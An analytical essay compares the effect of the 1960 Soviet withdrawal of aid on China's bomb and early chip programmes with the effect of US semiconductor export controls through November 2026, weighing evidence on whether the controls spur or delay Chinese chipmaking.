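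The Chinese Communist Party later changed its account. The Central Committee's *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of our Party* (1981) describes the difficulties of 1959–61 as "mainly due to the errors of the Great Leap Forward" and the errors of a political campaign against the Leap's critics. The resolution lists natural disasters and the cancelled Soviet contracts after these. The leaders of 1981 had their own reasons to criticise Mao's campaigns, but a party seldom blames itself for a famine without strong grounds.

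Later research supports this order. The Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* estimates that 30 million people starved and calls the disaster largely preventable. In *The Great Leap Forward*, the economists Li and Yang attribute 61 per cent of the collapse in grain output to central planning policies that moved resources from farming to industry and took so much grain from the peasants that they were too hungry to work properly. The Soviet withdrawal probably made an industrial slump worse, but it did not cause the famine. Beijing also chose to repay its Soviet debts quickly, although Giorcelli and Li note that it could have taken ten years.

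The official complaint of 1964 also seems to conflict with Mao's remark that Khrushchev's refusal was "excellent!" Both can be true if the refusal helped weapons research and hurt civilian industry, but then the bomb is a misleading example of how denial affects an economy.

### Computers and chips after the break

Computers and semiconductors (the materials used to make chips) are this period's closest match to the technology the United States now restricts. As with the bomb, China's programme began before the break and with Soviet help. From 1954, Soviet advisers helped the Chinese Academy of Sciences plan its work and found institutes, according to Li Zhang's *Soviet experts in Chinese Academy of Sciences*. In 1956 they helped draft a twelve-year science plan, and the government chose computers, semiconductors, radio electronics and automation for urgent development.

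According to *Emergency Measures* (2019), Red Sails' translation of an essay from the Chinese Maoist website Utopia, China sent 20 people to the Soviet Union for 18 months, and they became the core of China's computing profession. The Soviets helped with theory, components, production and training. In 1958 Chinese engineers adapted a Soviet design to build their first computer, the 103, and went on to make 36 of them. The 104 followed in 1959, modelled on a Soviet machine that was still under development. Chinese scientists used the 104 for calculations on the atomic bomb.

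Chinese work on electronics continued after the Soviet experts left. In 1960 a team led by the computer scientist Xia Peisu completed the 107, the first general-purpose computer of Chinese design. In 1964 a military institute in Harbin built a computer that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes. China produced its first integrated circuit, a chip that combines many components on one piece of material, in 1965, and built a computer that used such circuits in 1971. In 1975 a Shanghai factory made a memory chip that held 1,024 bits.

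The table compares some of these dates with American ones. The date of the first American integrated circuit is from *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (Tiffert, 2023), and the others are from the Utopia essay.

| First working example | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-transistor computer | 1958 | 1964 | 6 years |
| Integrated circuit | 1958 | 1965 | 7 years |
| Large-scale integrated circuit | 1968 | 1972 | 4 years |
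| Stepper (a machine that prints circuits on silicon automatically, one area at a time) | 1978 | 1985 | 7 years |

China was close behind the leaders in integrated circuits in 1965, though the size of the gap depends on the starting point. The Utopia essay dates the American integrated circuit to 1960, which makes China five years late. The South China Morning Post's *How China is still paying the price for squandering its chance* points out that China made its circuit only three years after the first ones went on sale in the United States, and before Taiwan or South Korea had a semiconductor industry.

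### A working chip and a chip industry

China made working integrated circuits in the laboratory but did not master manufacturing them. A laboratory can claim success once a single circuit works, even if most of the batch fails. A manufacturer has to make very large numbers of them, with few enough failures to keep the price low, and then do it again every few years with smaller components.

Circuit printing shows the difference. Chipmakers coat a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive layer and shine light on it through a patterned mask. In the earliest machines the mask touched the coating, and repeated contact spread dirt and ruined circuits, which was tolerable in a laboratory but not in a factory. By 1973 the American company Perkin-Elmer had built a system that projected the pattern from a distance. China built a contact machine in 1965, but it was 1981 before the Chinese Academy of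 Sciences completed a semi-automatic machine that kept the mask just clear of the silicon.

China's output figures are much worse than the dates. *The Fab visualizations* reports an estimate that more than 600 Chinese plants together made a tenth as many integrated circuits in a year as one large Japanese factory made in a month. The Utopia essay quotes a milder version, in which the Chinese total was a tenth of one Japanese plant's output, apparently for a full year. The two versions differ by a factor of twelve. Even in the milder one, the Japanese plant made about 6,000 times as many circuits as the average Chinese plant.

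Japan was also moving ahead. From 1976 to 1979, seven companies and the government ran a joint research programme on making finer circuits for large-scale chips, according to METI, the Japanese industry ministry. Chinese leaders knew they were behind. Golden's *Mobilizing to try to catch up in science and technology* reported that when American science journalists toured China after Mao's death, the national goal was to catch up with the United States, Europe and Japan by 2000.

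The Soviet withdrawal cannot explain all of this. China had no consumer electronics industry to buy chips in bulk, so it made them mainly for defence. From 1966 the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society, closed many universities. Western governments restricted sales to China throughout the period. Continued Soviet help might not have closed the gap, since the Soviet chip industry also trailed the American one. Still, two decades of near-isolation did not produce a competitive industry.

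### The Mao-era programme as a model for Huawei

The Utopia essay, published in May 2019 just after Washington cut off the telecoms company Huawei from its American suppliers, draws the opposite lesson. The author argues that China faced far greater difficulties after the Soviet break, yet came within four or five years of the United States in the 1970s, then threw that achievement away in the 1980s by importing computers and chips. The essay quotes Mao: "Blockade us for eight or ten years and China's problems will be solved." The author recommends responding to Huawei's predicament with a return to public ownership and a state-led effort to build every part of the supply chain at home.

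The author is right that the programme survived the break and trained many people. More than 6,000 students were taking computer science courses by 1966. The claimed gap of four or five years also fits some of the evidence. Intel began selling a 1,024-bit memory chip in 1970, five years before the Shanghai factory made one. But these are dates of first examples, and the gap in memory was widening. China developed a chip with sixteen times that capacity in 1983, about seven years after American companies did.

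The essay is much less convincing on production volume. It admits that Chinese manufacturing methods lagged well behind the West's, but rejects the comparison with the Japanese factory as unfair because American investors had transferred technology to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan on a large scale. That may be true, but it undermines Mao's welcome for a blockade, because if foreign technology put China's neighbours ahead, being denied it held China back. The essay similarly concedes that ASML, the Dutch company that now leads the world in chip-printing machines, began with a transfer of American technology.

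The essay doesn't really recommend isolation either. It praises China's 1970s practice of buying a few foreign machines through special channels, studying them and building its own versions. Nie Rongzhen had given similar advice in July 1960. The method might well suit Huawei, but it depends on continued access to foreign machines, which a complete blockade would end.

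## What the chip controls have done so far, and how the two cases differ

The American chip controls have helped to keep Chinese companies far behind their American rivals in computing power, but China now makes more of its own chips than when the controls began. Nobody has cleanly separated the controls' effect on that growth from the effect of Beijing's funding, which began years earlier. The Soviet precedent is also a poor match for the technology, because a country building its first bomb needs to succeed once with an old design, whereas chipmakers have to produce in volume and keep up with their competitors.

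### From the Huawei ban to the rule of November 2026

Before 2018, American companies could sell China products from across the chip supply chain. According to the Congressional Research Service, this trade helped China become competitive in some areas. In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* recounts how tightening restrictions on chips, design software and chipmaking machines then pushed the company out of the 5G phone market.

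On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended the restrictions from particular companies to China's chip industry as a whole. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* calls the new policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". The policy stopped Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, from selling their best ones to China.

The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In its first months it added 80 more Chinese firms to the Entity List. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and that summer it allowed them again. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, case by case instead of refusing them all. The newsletter AI Central describes this as the first substantive loosening since the controls began.

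The Commerce Department most recently tightened the controls in November 2026, when it closed a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported in August that American officials were mapping the practice after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it. Rhodium Group's research note *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) adds that the new rule requires licences for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of diversion to China is high. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

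### Evidence that the controls spurred China on

In August 2023, less than eleven months after the October rules, Huawei returned to the 5G market with a phone whose processor was made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. The processor was a 7-nanometre chip (smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips), a generation that the industry leader, TSMC of Taiwan, had begun making in volume in 2018. Huawei has since started building its own factories. Khalid (2026) writes in *The Chip War with China Is Failing* that its plants in Shenzhen could make 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale as early as 2026.

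Chinese companies are also making more of the machines that chip factories need. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* describes a joint effort by companies, ministries and local governments, and says producing the machines at home has become Beijing's top industrial priority. According to Tech Policy Press, Chinese firms that once preferred American chips increasingly design their products for Chinese ones, and Huawei executives openly acknowledge that US policy played a part. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that domestic companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

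This change in buying is the most convincing way controls could spur an industry. A Chinese data centre that can buy Nvidia's best chips has little reason to try Huawei's. Once Washington forbids the sale, Huawei gains a large protected market, and its engineers learn from their customers' complaints. The bomb programme had no equivalent because its only customer was the state. The best argument that controls spur China's chip industry therefore depends little on the Soviet case.

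But much of the growth began before the controls. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that the Chinese government has committed well over $150 billion to chips for 2014 to 2030, a period that began five years before Huawei's listing. China's capacity to make older types of chip grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025, and is now about half of the world total. China also rose quickly in industries that nobody had cut off. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites solar panels and electric cars, and notes that Tesla greatly improved the Chinese supply chain that now serves its competitors.

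The same difficulty affects a report that Hale (2026) covered in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. Chinese companies may well have cleared supply bottlenecks under the controls and profited from doing so, but we can't credit the controls without knowing which bottlenecks the companies would have left alone otherwise. Spending patterns are slightly better evidence. In early 2025 total Chinese investment in chips dipped slightly while spending on chipmaking equipment jumped by more than 53 per cent, as one would expect if China was afraid of losing its foreign machines.

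### What China still lacks

Rhodium Group projects that in 2027, unless Washington enforces the controls more strictly, the United States will have six or seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use. Chinese firms' computing power also relies heavily on American chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large power station, have ended up in China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced some of the routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The effort spent on getting these chips suggests that buyers can't easily find equivalents made in China.

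Chinese chip factories also depend on foreign machines. According to a report by US lawmakers, summarised in California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China's Chipmaking Industry*, Chinese firms legally bought more than $38 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, much of it highly sophisticated and from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. China still cannot build the most precise machines, and equipment shortages have reportedly held down yields (the share of chips that work). Huawei's Chinese-made chips therefore depend on foreign machines, much as the uranium that Chinese engineers enriched at Lanzhou depended on Soviet diffusers.

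Foreign competitors have taken some of the trade that American companies lost. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) uses a European Commission study to argue that American chip exports to China have fallen by 22 to 36 per cent since 2020 while other countries sold more. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) cites a survey in which 82 per cent of American firms waiting for export licences said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The US-China Business Council, whose members want to sell to China, ran the survey, and most of the products were already available in China. The survey is better evidence of lost sales than of a failure to restrict the most advanced chips.

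### What happened to companies that lost access

The best statistical evidence for the spur claim comes from an older and milder rule. In 2006 the US government proposed to restrict exports to China of 77 types of product with military uses. After public comments it dropped 18 of them, and in June 2007 it restricted the other 59. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had been importing the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones:

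effect of the rule = change at firms that lost access − change at firms that did not

The affected firms' imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent in value, yet their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications in those fields, but from a tiny base, so the increase was only 0.07 applications per firm per year.

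The affected firms' rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues matched the firms more closely, and their rise in total patent applications was no longer significant under another method that left far fewer firms in the sample. Only patent applications in the restricted fields rose significantly in both checks. The affected firms' sales fell slightly. The data end in 2013, so the chip subsidies that began in 2014 cannot explain the results, but earlier subsidies might. The comparison accounts for local policies that treated all firms in a county alike, but not for aid that Beijing directed at the restricted products.

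Studies of the Entity List, which is closer to today's controls, disagree. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing cut patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or 14.0 per cent after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners did no worse, and by some measures patented more. This is consistent with the evidence from Soviet-era steel plants, where contact with foreign experts mattered more in the long run than foreign equipment.

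*The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found the opposite, a rise in both patents and research spending at listed firms between 2017 and 2022. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, covered 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that research intensity rose by 16.58 per cent in the year after listing. Intensity usually means research spending divided by sales, so it can rise because sales fall. With spending unchanged, a drop in sales of about 14 per cent would produce the whole increase.

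A fall of that size is quite possible. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimate in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that listing cut firms' revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent. Most of the firms survived, and Albertson and colleagues suggest that state finance may soften or delay the damage.

None of these studies fully separates the effect of the controls from that of Chinese subsidies. Cao and colleagues come closest, because they compare firms within the same industry and year, which removes the effect of aid to the whole industry. But Beijing may give a company extra money because Washington has listed it. That money counts as part of the spur the controls gave Chinese firms, because it would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but money Beijing had already committed in 2014 does not. Company accounts seldom show which of the two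 a company received.

### The bomb and the chip compared

The Soviet lecturers of 1958 described a bomb design from 1951. Both superpowers had far better weapons by 1964, but a simple bomb was enough to make China a nuclear power. The value of an AI chip depends much more on what competitors have than a bomb's does. A Chinese factory that masters the chips of 2018 is still years behind, and its foreign competitors keep advancing. This difference favours the controls, though less for military uses in which an older chip is good enough.

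Quantity matters even more. The nuclear ministry could devote years and a large share of the country's best engineers to producing the uranium for a single device. AI developers need chips in very large numbers, and a factory that ruins most of its output will struggle to supply them at an affordable price. China's experience after 1965, when laboratories had working circuits that factories could not mass-produce, is a closer parallel than the bomb program. Still, the government can pay for some waste, and a domestic share of half the AI chip market would mean production well beyond laboratory scale.

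In 1960 the Soviet Union recalled its engineers within weeks, and China had no other source of help because Western governments were restricting their own sales. The chip controls, by contrast, depend on several governments and many companies, most of which would like to keep selling. When Chinese companies can smuggle or rent Nvidia chips, the controls delay them less, but these companies also have less need of Huawei's chips, which weakens the incentive to develop domestic ones.

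One recent measure closely resembles the recall of 1960. American officials have pressed Japan and the Netherlands to bar engineers at Tokyo Electron and ASML, two leading makers of chipmaking machines, from servicing equipment in Chinese factories. If know-how matters as much for chips as it did for steel, losing this service could do more lasting harm than a ban on some of the machines. But the chip factories start from a much stronger position than Chinese factories did in 1960, because they already employ experienced engineers and can buy older equipment.

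China's wealth is the critics' strongest point. When China lost its Soviet advisers in 1960, it was poor, starving and short of trained people, and it had almost no civilian market for electronics, yet it still finished an atomic bomb. In 2026 it has huge factories, plenty of engineers and millions of customers, and the restrictions are only partial, so it can surely do more. This wealth is a reason to expect that the controls won't hold China back permanently, but it isn't evidence that they speed China up, because a rich China would also have done more without any restrictions.

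### CoCom, the rival precedent

CoCom, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, lasted from 1949 to 1994 and resembles the chip controls more closely than the end of Soviet aid does. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno find that it may have slowed the Soviet Union but leaked badly. In 1978 the head of the Pentagon's export control work estimated that the restrictions had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. He was judging his own programme, however, and soon afterwards the CIA reported that the Soviets were catching up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had become much quieter. The cause was machinery for making better propellers, which a Japanese and a Norwegian company had sold to Moscow.

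CoCom is evidence against the claim that export controls spur a country to build its own industry. The Soviet Union did not develop a competitive chip industry under more than forty years of restrictions. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the Soviet lag mainly to an economy that could not absorb or spread even the technology it obtained, and they argue that China is much better at this. If so, the same controls should hold China back less than they held back the Soviet Union. The Soviet failure is also weak evidence of how a market economy would respond to the same pressure.

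They also expect the coalition to weaken. CoCom's members quarrelled and cheated even though the Soviet army threatened Western Europe directly and they had little trade to lose. China threatens most American allies less than the Soviet Union did and buys far more from them. This argument is persuasive over decades, but it has less force against a policy that needs to work for only a few years.

### When is a delay worth the lost leverage?

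Supporters of the controls usually expect them only to delay China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, argues in a September 2025 paper that well-designed controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to build the most advanced AI, and that the United States can meanwhile expand allied production, tighten enforcement and put its own AI to use. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, agrees that controls can delay China but warns that they cannot secure a lasting American lead without sustained investment at home. On this view, if China's chip industry eventually caught up, that would not prove the policy had failed, just as China's 1964 nuclear test does not prove that Moscow gained nothing by withholding its help.

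Even a short delay may have helped Moscow, because it signed a partial nuclear test ban with Washington and London in August 1963, fourteen months before China's first test. If the withdrawal delayed the bomb by one to two years, China might otherwise have tested before the treaty was signed, which Soviet leaders had said in 1959 that they feared.

For AI, the equivalent would be recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether this will soon give the leading country a decisive advantage or only speed up progress gradually. If the advantage is decisive, even a year's delay could matter enormously. Some supporters add that the United States can risk slowing AI development for safety's sake only if China slows too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects gradual progress and argues that Washington would do better to keep China dependent on American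 technology.

The table gives Rhodium Group's estimates of American computing power in 2030 under each of the two policies, as a multiple of what Chinese firms would have.

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Allow sales and supervised rental | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If the critics are entirely right and strict controls would turn slow Chinese growth into fast growth, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as if Washington had allowed sales and Chinese production had grown slowly. If strict controls sped up Chinese growth by less than that, they would leave a larger American lead than allowing sales would. These are projections, and the lower row assumes that Washington stops the smuggling and rentals it has so far failed to stop. The balance could also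 shift after 2030, when China would have a strong industry of its own and Washington would have much less to withhold.

That loss of leverage matters only if Washington could have used it. Moscow got little from China in return for nuclear aid even before it cut the aid off. American leverage over chips is probably greater, because Chinese companies still want them, but Washington has already used up part of it. AI Central argues that Chinese planners learned from repeated reversals not to rely on American chips, and notes that Beijing had launched a $47.5 billion chip fund in May 2024, well before the H200 rule. According to Rhodium Group, Beijing now tries to do without American chips even when it could buy them. Renewed sales in 2026 would therefore win back less influence than continued sales would have preserved in 2019, so even a short delay is easier to justify now than it was then.
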